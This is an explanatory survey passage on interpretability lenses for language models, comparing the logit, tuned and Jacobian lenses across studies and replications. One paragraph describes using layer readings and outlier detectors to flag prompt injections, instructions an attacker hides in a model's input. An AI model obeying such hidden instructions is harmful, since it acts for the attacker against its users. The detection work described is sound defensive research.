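Belrose and colleagues tested how specific a translator is to its layer by applying each of Pythia 12B's translators to the other layers and measuring how much worse the predictions became. Nearby layers could usually share a translator with little loss in prediction quality, and the loss was larger where the layers' covariance matrices were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78). This is stronger evidence for a gradual change of coordinates than the covariances alone. Translators also remain usable after a model is fine-tuned. On a sample of general text, a lens trained on LLaMA 13B and applied to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On chat data, the two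 lenses did not differ significantly.

The researchers also used the sequence of readings to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input. They fitted standard outlier detectors to normal prompts for Pythia 12B, then tested them on a mix of normal prompts and prompts with an injected command. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. The logit lens gave worse results on most tasks. But a simple distance measure on the hidden states of a single middle layer did at least as well on eight of the nine, so detection doesn't require turning hidden states into words.

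### Causal basis extraction

A lens can predict the output well by relying on directions that the model itself ignores. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which finds the directions that matter most to the lens and then tests them on the model:

1. Take a direction v in the hidden states of one layer. Erase it by setting each state's component along v to that component's average over the dataset.
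2. Compute the lens's output before and after the erasure. The average KL divergence between the two is the influence of v on the lens.
3. Search for the direction with the greatest influence.
4. Search again among the directions at right angles to those already found, and repeat to get a list. Sort the list by influence, because the search is imperfect and sometimes finds a stronger direction late.
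5. Go back to the model. Erase each direction from its hidden states at that layer, at all positions, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the final output changes.

The first step uses the average instead of zero for the same reason that the tuned lens includes b_l. A component might have the same large positive value on every prompt. Setting it to zero would disrupt the model even though the component contains no information about the input.

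At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a strong effect on the lens and a weak one on the model, but the reverse did occur. Even directions that barely affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the lens misses some of what affects later layers.

A direction that strongly affects both the lens's output and the model's could still affect them differently, such as by raising the probability of "dog" in one and "the" in the other. In a further test on Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced the part of a hidden state that lies along the lens's ten most influential directions with the same part from another text, then compared the resulting changes in the lens's and the model's log probabilities. The changes were more alike in later layers than in earlier ones,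 and somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

These are causal interventions, so they are evidence that the model uses the directions the lens relies on. They don't show that the model has computed the lens's top token by that layer.

### Reading an answer too early

Suppose that a model given the prompt "The currency of the country that contains Kyoto is the" represents "Japan" by layer 15 and looks up "yen" at layer 25. A researcher who reads layer 15 would like to see "Japan", but the translator is trained only to match the final output, which is "yen". If states that encode "Japan" and "currency" often precede "yen" in the training text, training rewards the translator for mapping those states to "yen". The tuned lens then shows "yen" ten layers before the model computes it.

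*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, makes this objection in general terms, warning that the learned transformations may hide intermediate steps and give readings that resemble the final output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides some direct evidence. In its experiments, as summarized in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the tuned lens tended to skip to the final answer on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps. That finding is part of the case for the Jacobian lens, which the next section covers.

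The usual defense of the tuned lens is that an affine map is too simple to compute what the skipped layers compute. It can rotate, stretch and shift the state, but it can't apply the nonlinear functions that MLPs depend on. For example, if a later MLP computes the concept described earlier, which is "yes" when two entries of the state have the same sign, no affine map on the earlier layer can compute it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes the same limit in attention heads. If a head's output points toward the answer only after a later MLP has processed it, the head scores low with or without the tuned lens.

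An affine map can still answer the currency question, because the question needs no nonlinear step. Suppose "Japan" adds 2 points each to "yen" and "Tokyo", and "currency" adds 2 points each to "yen" and "euro". The totals are 4 for "yen" and 2 for each of the others, and an affine map can compute them. It can also store many such associations, because a 1,600 by 1,600 matrix can send 1,600 linearly independent directions to any chosen targets. A tuned lens therefore can't complete every computation early, but it can complete the simple lookups that people often want to watch.

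Belrose and colleagues also argue that because the translator is trained to match the model's output, training doesn't reward it for learning anything beyond what the model has learned. This is a good answer to the worry that a probe might pick up facts the model hasn't learned, but it doesn't establish the layer at which the model retrieves a fact it has learned, such as that Japan's currency is the yen. Causal basis extraction can't establish this either, because erasing the "Japan" direction at layer 15 would lower the probability of "yen" in both the lens and the model, whether or not the model had already computed "yen" by then.

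The tuned lens's trained map can make a model's weights look more meaningful than they are. Belrose and colleagues projected vectors from the weight matrices of a small Pythia model into the vocabulary and scored each list of top tokens by how similar the tokens were in meaning. As a control, they shuffled the entries of the matrices. For one type of attention vector, the score rose from 0.116 with the logit lens to 0.167 with the tuned lens, but the score for the shuffled matrices also rose, from 0.070 to 0.116, so the gap between real and shuffled barely changed. The gap was larger with the tuned lens for five of the eight types of vector they tested and smaller for the other three. They warn that without the control, the improvement would look far greater than it was.

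### What the training target decides

FAR and EleutherAI describe a reading as the best prediction one can make from a layer's hidden states. This describes what a given kind of decoder can find, which is different from what the model has computed so far. "Best prediction" also leaves open what the lens should predict. William S suggests training the map to recover the input token instead, in *william s s shortform*, a forum note based on a conversation with a researcher who worked on the tuned lens. For the same hidden state, one lens could return "is" as the next token and the other "Needle" as the input token, and both could be right.

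A third possible target for the tuned lens is the true probability of each next token. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, sequences of 20,000 letters from artificial random processes. They had designed or chosen the processes, so they knew the exact probability of each next letter, and they trained tuned lenses to match these probabilities instead of the model's output. For most combinations of model and process, the lens came closer to the true probabilities than the model's own final prediction did. The hidden states therefore contained usable information that the model's output did not fully reflect. Someone who wants to know what information a layer contains may prefer this target, but a lens trained this way is a poor guide to what the model is about to output.

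The training target also affects the shape of a plot. Training brings each layer's reading as close to the final output as an affine map allows, so we would expect a smooth approach to the answer from almost any network whose layers build on each other. An image classifier that detects lines first, then eyes, then faces would produce a similar curve, because faces are easier to classify from eyes than from lines. The curve shows that useful information becomes easier to extract with depth, but not that the network holds a draft answer from the start and keeps revising it.

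### Tests on newer models

The tuned lens has had mixed results on newer models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trained tuned lenses on 100 million tokens of web text and scored how well their readings recovered several kinds of content. For geography in Gemma-2-2B, the score at layer 22 was 0.260 with the logit lens and 0.698 with the tuned lens.

In a Qwen model, the score at the last layer rose from 0.002 to 0.576, but this increase is harder to interpret. The logit lens should match the model's own output at that layer, so the near-zero score could come from a calculation error that training then partly corrected. Gemma's last layer scored badly with both lenses. The paper suggests that this layer structures its representations differently, but a calculation error could also explain the result.

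The study also used both lenses to choose a layer for steering Gemma-2-2B. For four of five kinds of content, the layer where the logit lens scored highest was the best or close to the best. The tuned lens identified the best layer only for geography. For analogies it pointed to layer 21 instead of 24, and steering there achieved only 8% of the best result. The paper attributes this to the steering vector acting on the output through the model's own normalization and W_U, without a learned correction. The tuned lens can find content in a form that the model's output step does not yet respond to.

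*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that a tuned lens made readings slightly worse on four of six models. Its lens used a diagonal matrix, which can rescale each entry but can't mix entries. In the toy model, such a matrix could turn (0, 2) into (0, 1) or (0, 5), but not into (2, 0). The paper calls this a conservative test and treats a failure as stronger evidence that the content isn't readable. It seems more reasonable to treat a failure as weaker evidence, since a lens that can't rotate could miss content that a rotation has hidden.

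Sometimes the choice of lens makes little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which asks when open models can explain closed ones, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses on 100 held-out prompts and found no sign of a significant effect on its results. The paper describes this check as exploratory and trained each lens only once.

The tuned lens did worst on images. Many models that accept pictures convert them into vectors and place these among the word vectors of an ordinary language model. *LatentLens* (2026) compared lenses on these visual tokens in four combinations of language model and image encoder. The tuned lens improved on the logit lens in only one, from 7.1% to 8.9%, and was worse in the other three. In the combination where it helped, the paper's own method, LatentLens, reached 62.3%. A likely reason for the poor result is that the tuned lens is trained to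 match the model's final output. These models are usually not trained to predict what follows an image vector, so their final output at those positions may not be worth matching.

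## How the Jacobian lens uses a layer's average effect on the output

The tuned lens can show "yen" at a layer where the model has only computed "Japan", because its translators learn to match the final output. The Jacobian lens also puts a matrix in front of the logit lens. Researchers compute this matrix by averaging, over many texts, how small changes to a layer's hidden states affect the final hidden states, without training it to predict anything. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

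### What a Jacobian measures

A derivative is the rate at which a function's output changes when its input changes slightly. The derivative of x² at x = 3 is 6, so raising x by 0.01 raises x² by about 0.06. A function from vectors to vectors has one derivative for each pair of output and input entries, and the Jacobian is the matrix of all these derivatives. The number in row i and column j is the rate at which output entry i changes with input entry j.

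In the toy model from the previous section, one layer rotates the state for "Paris" from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and a later layer rotates it back by turning (x, y) into (y, −x). The first output entry rises one for one with y, and the second falls one for one with x, so the later layer's Jacobian has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). This is the same matrix that the tuned lens had to learn. Multiplying (0, 2) by it gives (2, 0), which the logit lens decodes as "Paris".

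The Jacobian lens doesn't correct a constant shift, which the tuned lens corrects with its vector b_l. Suppose a later layer subtracts the (0, 3) that an earlier layer added. The later layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix I, because the derivative of a constant is zero, so the Jacobian lens would still decode the state (2, 3) as "Rome".

### Building the lens

The toy rotation has the same Jacobian everywhere, but the layers of a real model are nonlinear, so their Jacobian changes with the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average it:

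J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

Here h_l,t is the hidden state at layer l and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final hidden state at the same position or a later one. The reading is then

p_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_l · h_l))

If J_l is the identity matrix, this is exactly the logit lens. The averaging used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to the model's pretraining data, and works as follows:

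1. Run the model on a sequence and keep the hidden states of every layer.
2. Pick one entry of the final hidden state and add up its values over all positions.
3. Run a backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training. It gives the derivative of that sum with respect to every hidden state at every layer.
4. Average the derivatives over positions. For each layer, the result is one row of J_l.
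5. Repeat for every entry of the final state and every sequence, then average over the sequences.

A model with vectors of 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 backward passes per sequence, though software can run them in batches. Step 2 adds up the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the lens to a type of model called Mamba, defines the lens with the sum. With sequences of equal length, the two versions differ only by a constant factor, which the normalization cancels.

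Each token has its own direction at each layer, given by the corresponding row of W_U · J_l. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes it as the direction in which a small step raises the token's score fastest, on average over contexts.

### Why average over contexts

Suppose a direction at layer 20 encodes "France", and a small step along it changes the logits of later words in three prompts like this:

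| What the prompt asks for | "France" | "Paris" | "euro" | "French" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | +1 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Currency | +1 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Language | +1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Average | +1 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 |

The Jacobian for the first prompt alone would rank "Paris" first, which reflects how the model uses "France" in that context. Averaging over the three prompts recovers the concept itself, but the result depends on the mix of texts. If two of the three prompts asked for a capital, "Paris" would average 1.33 and rank first. In experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, restricting the texts or leaving out certain positions brought no meaningful improvement.

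*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) uses the Jacobian of a single prompt to rewrite the model's computation on that input as a linear system. An ordinary Jacobian wouldn't work, because multiplying a derivative by its input doesn't generally give back the output. For x² at x = 3, the derivative is 6 and the product is 6 · 3 = 18, but the output is 9. If one of the two factors in x · x is treated as a constant, the derivative is 3 and the product is 9. Golden changes the gradient computation so that the Jacobian reproduces the prediction almost exactly, in models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. This method is suited to studying how one prompt led to one output, whereas the Jacobian lens describes how a state tends to affect the output across prompts.

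### Why include later positions

Models often retrieve information before they use it. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in his contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The model retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", although the next token is far more likely to be "plays". Strengthening "basketball" in the model's internal state at "Jordan" hardly affects the next token, but it raises the probability that the model predicts "basketball" at "of", four positions later.

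The Jacobian lens therefore ranks a token highly if the state makes it more likely now or later, on average over many texts. The model may never output that token for the current prompt. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five on request, the lens ranked "halfway" and "done" highly, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the output.

It isn't clear how much of the lens's advantage comes from later positions. Gurnee and colleagues tried variants that count only the effect on the current position or only the effect on later ones, and describe their different recipes as scoring fairly consistently. Nanda concludes from the same experiments that a lens limited to the current position does only slightly better than the logit lens, which would mean that later positions account for most of the advantage. The future lens, an older method, is also used to look for upcoming words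 in a single hidden state, but it relies on a decoder trained to predict them.

### Why use derivatives instead of regression

Nanda treats the tuned lens as a form of regression, which picks up whatever usually follows from "Japan", including what later layers compute. A derivative instead measures the effect of increasing "Japan" very slightly, and that increase is too small to trigger new computation.

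A later MLP might add "yen" once the strength s of "Japan" passes a threshold. Suppose its output is 0 up to s = 0.5, rises linearly to 2 at s = 1.5, and stays there. If s is always either 0 or 2 in real text, the regression line through (0, 0) and (2, 2) has a slope of 1. The derivative is 0 at both points, so the average Jacobian is 0. A lens based on regression would therefore show "yen" at this layer, and one based on the Jacobian would not. The Jacobian result is better for finding intermediate steps, but it misses the causal effect of "Japan" on "yen" in this example.

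How much the two methods differ depends on how the hidden states are distributed. By Stein's lemma, the average Jacobian and a least-squares regression would give the same matrix if the hidden states were normally distributed and the final state depended only on h_l. An s that is always 0 or 2 is far from normally distributed, so the methods can give different matrices. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a related argument to connect the Jacobian lens to the optimal linear readout, and works out the errors that arise when states aren't normally distributed and layers aren't linear.

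### The comparison on Claude models

In its appendices, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the three lenses on prompts with a known intermediate step. Layer numbers in the paper run from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. One prompt leads to the answer "red" by way of the planet Mars:

| Lens | Map before normalization and W_U | Top tokens on the Mars prompt |
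|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | none | fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | A_l · h + b_l, trained to match the output | "red" from layer 38 onward |
| Jacobian lens | J_l · h, the average effect on final states | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

"Mars" appears in the tuned lens, but at lower ranks, behind the model's eventual answer. On prompts about a fluorescent protein and a face drawn in text characters, the logit lens produced mostly noise, while the Jacobian lens produced a coherent sequence.

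For a larger test, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts: multi-hop facts, word associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry, and typos. Each prompt requires the model to compute a concept that has a single-token name and appears in neither the input nor the output. They read one chosen position and counted a concept as found if it ranked among the top k tokens at any layer. They plotted the share of concepts found against log k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1.

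The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-hop facts and associations and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the researchers read the lenses at a period or line break, where the likely next token has little to do with the concept.

The score counts a concept as found if a lens finds it at any layer, which helps the logit lens. As Nanda notes, intermediate concepts probably remain in late layers, where the logit lens works well, so the score may understate how much earlier the Jacobian lens finds them. The Jacobian lens's directions also had larger causal effects. On the multi-hop prompts, ablating them changed the output about twice as much as ablating the other lenses' directions.

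The order reverses when the lenses are judged on how well they predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was the best predictor at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the Jacobian lens was the worst. Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens's readings were further from the final output than the logit lens's. The paper treats this as an advantage, because a lens meant to show intermediate steps shouldn't show the final output early. Next-token accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well the Jacobian lens works.

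Up to about layer 33, the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses all give different readings, none of them meaningful. The tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity there, and when the researchers removed its constant b_l, its readings became almost the same as the logit lens's. Its better predictions in early layers therefore come from adding the same vector to every state, which gives no information about the particular input. Between layers 38 and 58, the Jacobian lens starts to show intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly misses. Their readings then converge, and in the last few layers all three lenses show the next token.

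Gurnee and colleagues still find the logit lens "quite useful in practice" because it captures much of the same content as the Jacobian lens in the layers where it works. In their experience, the tuned lens has added nothing useful to these two.

All these results come from Anthropic's closed models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some checks on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Outside researchers can't rerun the experiments on these models because the weights aren't public, but Anthropic released the code and test prompts, so others can repeat the procedure on open models.

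### Choices and cost

The lens that Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5 differs from the formula in that it measures effects on the second-to-last layer instead of the last. Including the last layer sometimes added noise, and leaving it out gave slightly better readings. Another variant holds the attention weights fixed during the backward pass, so a change in a state can alter what attention copies but not which positions it copies from. This sometimes strengthened the causal effects. Because a few positions have extreme derivatives, the researchers also tried using medians instead of means, and leaving out positions with unusually large hidden states.

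The Jacobian lens can be built from far fewer than 1,000 sequences. On Sonnet 4.5, a version built from ten outperformed both other lenses, and more data improved it modestly. Nanda's group built one for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B from four sequences in about an hour on eight H200 GPUs, but they checked its quality only lightly.

### Reproductions on open models

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, gives a small example using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" on Gemma 3 4B. The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26 of 34, while the Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24.

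Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia attempted a broader reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 sequences and new versions of the test sets. They count multilingual prompts, typos and associations as successes, although the scores on associations looked poor. The result on multi-hop facts was weaker. Changing the direction for the final answer worked better than changing the one for the intermediate concept, perhaps because their questions were too easy. The results on poetry and arithmetic did not replicate, and the group can't tell whether the model or their setup was the cause.

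*JLence*, a hobby project, reports results on four smaller models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. For a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, with "France" close behind, while the logit lens didn't rank "Paris" first until layer 31. This doesn't prove that the model had looked up the capital by layer 25. "Paris" is the final answer, and a state that encodes only "France" could make "Paris" more likely in enough contexts for the Jacobian lens to show it before the lookup happens.

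The Jacobian lens's advantage may depend on the size of the model. In the same project, the logit lens matched the model's own top token at least as often as the Jacobian lens did in the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the Jacobian lens matched it more often at layer 19, 10.7% of the time compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. The tutorial *The Jacobian lens* also reports higher scores for the Jacobian lens on a 0.8-billion-parameter model, but both lenses scored too low for the lead to mean much. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the Jacobian lens scored 0.039 on poetry and 0.053 on associations, while the logit lens scored 0.031 and 0.003.

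The most negative report is *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a forum post by a self-described beginner. Its main test scored how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It also came last on this measure in Anthropic's comparison. In a second test, at layer 9, the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting each of the next five tokens. This result is harder to dismiss because the task is closer to the lens's purpose. However, the Jacobian lens could still have found unspoken concepts, which neither test measured. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

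The post also shows that a lens can score well without decoding anything meaningful from a layer. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J_l made the Jacobian lens outscore the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but its top tokens across 60 prompts were just nine different filler tokens, such as commas. Skipping the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the typical rank of the correct token in early layers from 8,320 to 408, though the logit lens still performed much better.

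The choice of lens can also make little difference in a large model. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studied how DeepSeek V3 adds two facts while processing a row of meaningless dots. On 244 correctly answered examples, both lenses read each of three hidden values most accurately at the same layer and position, with accuracies at most two percentage points apart. For the sum, that was the layer just before the output, where the lenses should nearly agree anyway. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found that the lenses disagreed most in the first third of Minerva-7B, as on Claude, but cautioned that a count of disagreements doesn't show which lens is right.

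### What the lens can miss

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens ranks only single tokens, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words and "blackmail" as the fragment "black". Nanda adds that many models split numbers into digits, so an intermediate result of twenty-two may have its own direction but no single token.

Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens for longer words. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word, and averaged the hidden states at the end of those passages. They then subtracted the average for all other words and rescaled the result to correct for directions in which hidden states vary a lot anyway. On multi-hop prompts, the template lens worked about equally well for hidden words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens got sharply worse as the words got longer. But the template lens, like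 the tuned lens, sometimes skips the hidden word and shows the answer, and building it takes a few hundred runs of the model per word. For whole phrases, the paper describes an "oracle lens", which requires training two additional models.

A ranking also doesn't show how concepts are related. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model has linked the number to the spider's legs or represents all three without that link. Some readings make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these are noise from the averaging, concepts without a one-word name, or real content they fail to recognize.

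The Jacobian lens's readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the model. The early layers may not contain such concepts yet, or may encode them in a form that the lens can't decode. *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers* suggests that the lens is at fault, because errors accumulate as the backward pass moves from the final layer to the early ones. The post proposes the R-lens, which changes the rules of the backward pass to reduce these errors. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matching Jacobian lenses and R-lenses for eight models, so others can compare the two. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that the R-lens can change which directions stand out, especially in early layers, but still ranks the same vocabulary.

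A single average may also be too coarse for hidden states that later layers process differently. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with adjustable weights.

Even when the lens's readings are clear, they leave most of the hidden state undescribed, so a concept can be present in a layer without ever appearing in the ranking. When Gurnee and colleagues approximated hidden states with up to about 25 of the lens's token directions, these typically accounted for no more than 10% of the variance, though variance isn't the same as information.

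## What layer-by-layer readings have found

Researchers have used lenses to track how a prediction develops across layers, see which language an intermediate layer favors, look for correct answers that appear in intermediate layers but not in the output, and read content that the output never states in plain words. Most of these studies use the logit lens or the tuned lens, so a pattern they report may come from the lens rather than the model.

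### Frequent words in early layers

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut Wikipedia paragraphs off at random points and sorted each layer's top token by how common it is in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text. In Pythia 6.9B, they accounted for more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer, but only about a third of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of these early top tokens were no longer the top token at the last layer.

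The paper calls this pattern "Guess-then-Refine". Early layers have little information about the context, so the model first predicts tokens that are often correct regardless of context. Later layers replace them with tokens that fit the context.

With the logit lens, the pattern reverses, and most early top tokens fall outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the logit lens failing on early layers. A nearly random reading will mostly produce rare tokens, because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of them. If so, the evidence for early guesses comes only from the tuned lens, which also favors certain tokens by default.

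If a translator can extract nothing from a state, the best it can do is return the model's average prediction, whose top token is a very common one whatever the prompt. The translator's constant vector b_l can produce this prediction by itself. On Claude, the tuned lens's better predictions in early layers came from this vector. A share of 75% may therefore mean only that the lens finds little information at layer 1.

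Gupta and colleagues considered whether the lens itself makes common tokens dominate in early layers. They found that its average probability for each token in those layers matches the final output's, so it doesn't inflate common tokens overall. But a lens that ignored the state and always output these averages would also pass this test. They also note that every layer's translator has the same training objective, yet common tokens dominate only in early layers. A lens that defaulted to common tokens when the state was uninformative would produce the same pattern, because states become more informative with depth.

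In their best check, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers, so the extra weight that training gives common tokens doesn't seem to be the whole cause. But the test covers only one word, and because b_l acts through W_U, training it to favor "a" and "of" could also raise "the". Removing b_l, or giving the lens hidden states from unrelated text, would be a more direct test. Even if early states favor common tokens, this doesn't show that later layers use that preference.

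The same doubt applies to the paper's finding that easy words appear early. When the model's final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top rank around layer 5 of 32 in both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. Nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. But a lens that shows "the" by default will match the final prediction early whenever that prediction is "the", regardless of what the early layers have computed. The paper backs up the result by measuring how often each layer's top token matches the final one, but this check uses the same tuned lens.

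In Pythia 6.9B, when the answer to a factual question had three tokens, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. A default can't explain these results. The likely reason is that by the time the model predicts "City", the text already contains "New York", so the model can complete a familiar phrase without recalling the fact again.

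The paper also reports that the first token of a longer answer takes more layers than a one-token answer, about 25 compared with 15 in Pythia. It suggests this is because the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer. But the two groups contain different facts, and the gap disappeared when Gupta and colleagues looked at wrong answers.

Their strongest evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where they could check the lens with an intervention. On exam questions with the options A to D, the tuned lens shows all four letters reaching the top ranks by about the middle of the model, and their order keeps changing after that. They then took the hidden state at the answer position from a different task, with the options "positive" and "negative", and patched it into the same layer while the model processed an exam question. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an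 early layer, but from a certain depth on it answered "positive" or "negative".

In three of the four models, this switch happened near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama 3 8B, the lens placed the switch too late, partly because "neutral" and lowercase letters took up some of the top ranks. The patching doesn't depend on any lens, so the change between the two halves of the model is real. But the patching doesn't establish that the model first collects the options and then compares them. An early patch may fail just because later attention layers copy the actual question in again.

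### Does the model work in English?

According to *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), by Wendler and colleagues, Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text, tends to use English internally even when the input and output are in other languages. Zhong and colleagues later found that LLM-jp, a family of models trained on Japanese and English, leans toward Japanese. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025), which recounts both results, calls the language that appears in a model's intermediate layers its latent language.

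An English reading has two possible explanations. The model may convert its input into English words and translate them at the end. Or it may use concepts shared by all its languages that happen to lie closer to English tokens than to others. A toy model without normalization shows how the second explanation could work. The first entry of a state encodes the concept of a flower, and the second encodes "write this in Japanese". The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "flower" and (0.8, 0.6) for its Japanese translation, "花".

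| State | Logit of "flower" | Logit of "花" | Probability of "flower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer: (2, 0) | 2 | 1.6 | 0.60 |
| Last layer: (2, 2) | 2 | 2.8 | 0.31 |

The logit lens shows English in the middle layers and Japanese in the final ones. The middle layers may still represent only the concept, in no particular language. The result for LLM-jp doesn't settle this, because more Japanese training text could make a model work in Japanese or just move the shared concepts closer to Japanese tokens.

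Translation errors would be better evidence than lens readings of whether a model translates through English words or through concepts shared across languages. English uses "spring" for both a season and a metal coil, while French has "printemps" and "ressort". A model that translates through English words should therefore sometimes confuse the two when translating from French into Japanese. Using shared concepts would not cause this confusion, even if the lens showed "spring" for both.

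*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* tested whether models perform better when their latent language stays the same from layer to layer. The researchers tested Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and LLM-jp-3 on translation and on questions about particular countries, with 2,000 questions per language or language pair. To disturb the latent language, they added long passages about English-, Japanese- or Chinese-speaking regions, followed by an instruction to act accordingly. These passages filled 20% to 100% of the model's maximum input length.

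They applied the logit lens to the second half of the layers and used software to label the tokens' language. Their consistency score weights the KL divergence between neighboring layers' readings by the probability of each language. A lower score means a steadier latent language, so the hypothesis predicts a negative correlation between score and accuracy.

On the country questions, when both the questions and the passages were in English, the correlation was −0.97 for LLM-jp-3 and +0.98 for Gemma 3. Each correlation was calculated from only five points, and Gemma 3's score rounded to 0.02 at all five. The underlying results are more useful than the correlations, because they show that Gemma 3's latent language stayed English as the passages got longer, while its accuracy fell from 29% to 12%.

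The paper concludes that a consistent latent language is not always necessary for good performance, because models adapt to the target language near the last layers. The Gemma figures support a slightly different conclusion, that a consistent latent language is not sufficient for it. Passage length is a serious confounder for both conclusions, because tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens would probably lower accuracy in any language.

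The score is also an imperfect measure of language. KL divergence between two layers rises when one Japanese word replaces another, even though the language hasn't changed. On Japanese questions with Japanese passages, the method labeled Gemma 3's latent language as Chinese at four of the five lengths. Gemma 3 may lean toward Chinese, but the two languages share many written characters, so it's often unclear which language a single token belongs to. The paper left out translation between Japanese and Chinese for this reason.

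### Correct answers that fade in late layers

Language models are bad at counting the letters in a word. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that models often work out the correct count and then suppress it. They tested models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with correct answers split evenly among 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

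The researchers then trained a linear probe for each letter to predict its count in a word from the model's hidden states, and tested the probes on words not seen in training. At the last token of the word, accuracy was above 80% at most layers in all models, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

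So a probe can find information about the count, but this doesn't mean that the model has computed the answer. A probe for the letter "p" can succeed if the state at "apple" encodes the word's spelling, in which case the probe may be doing the counting. The model still has to pick out the letter in question, count its occurrences, and bring the result to the end of the prompt.

The evidence for suppression comes from the logit lens. Datta and colleagues used it to track the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap widened by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last MLP, 9 at the last attention step and 8 at the last MLP. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all the widening, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP. Larger models and instruction-tuned ones showed a similar pattern.

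These averages cover about 100 prompts, all of which the model answered incorrectly, and this selection could produce the pattern without any suppression. Suppose the correct answer is "2" and the model says "1". In a middle layer, the lens might give each digit a probability of 0.1% because other tokens take up most of the probability there. At the last layer, "1" has 60% and "2" has 25%. The gap between the two digits has grown from 0 to 35 percentage points, even though the probability of the correct answer has risen from 0.1% to 25%. Whenever the model answers incorrectly, the gap must end above zero, and it will start near zero wherever the lens gives both digits little probability.

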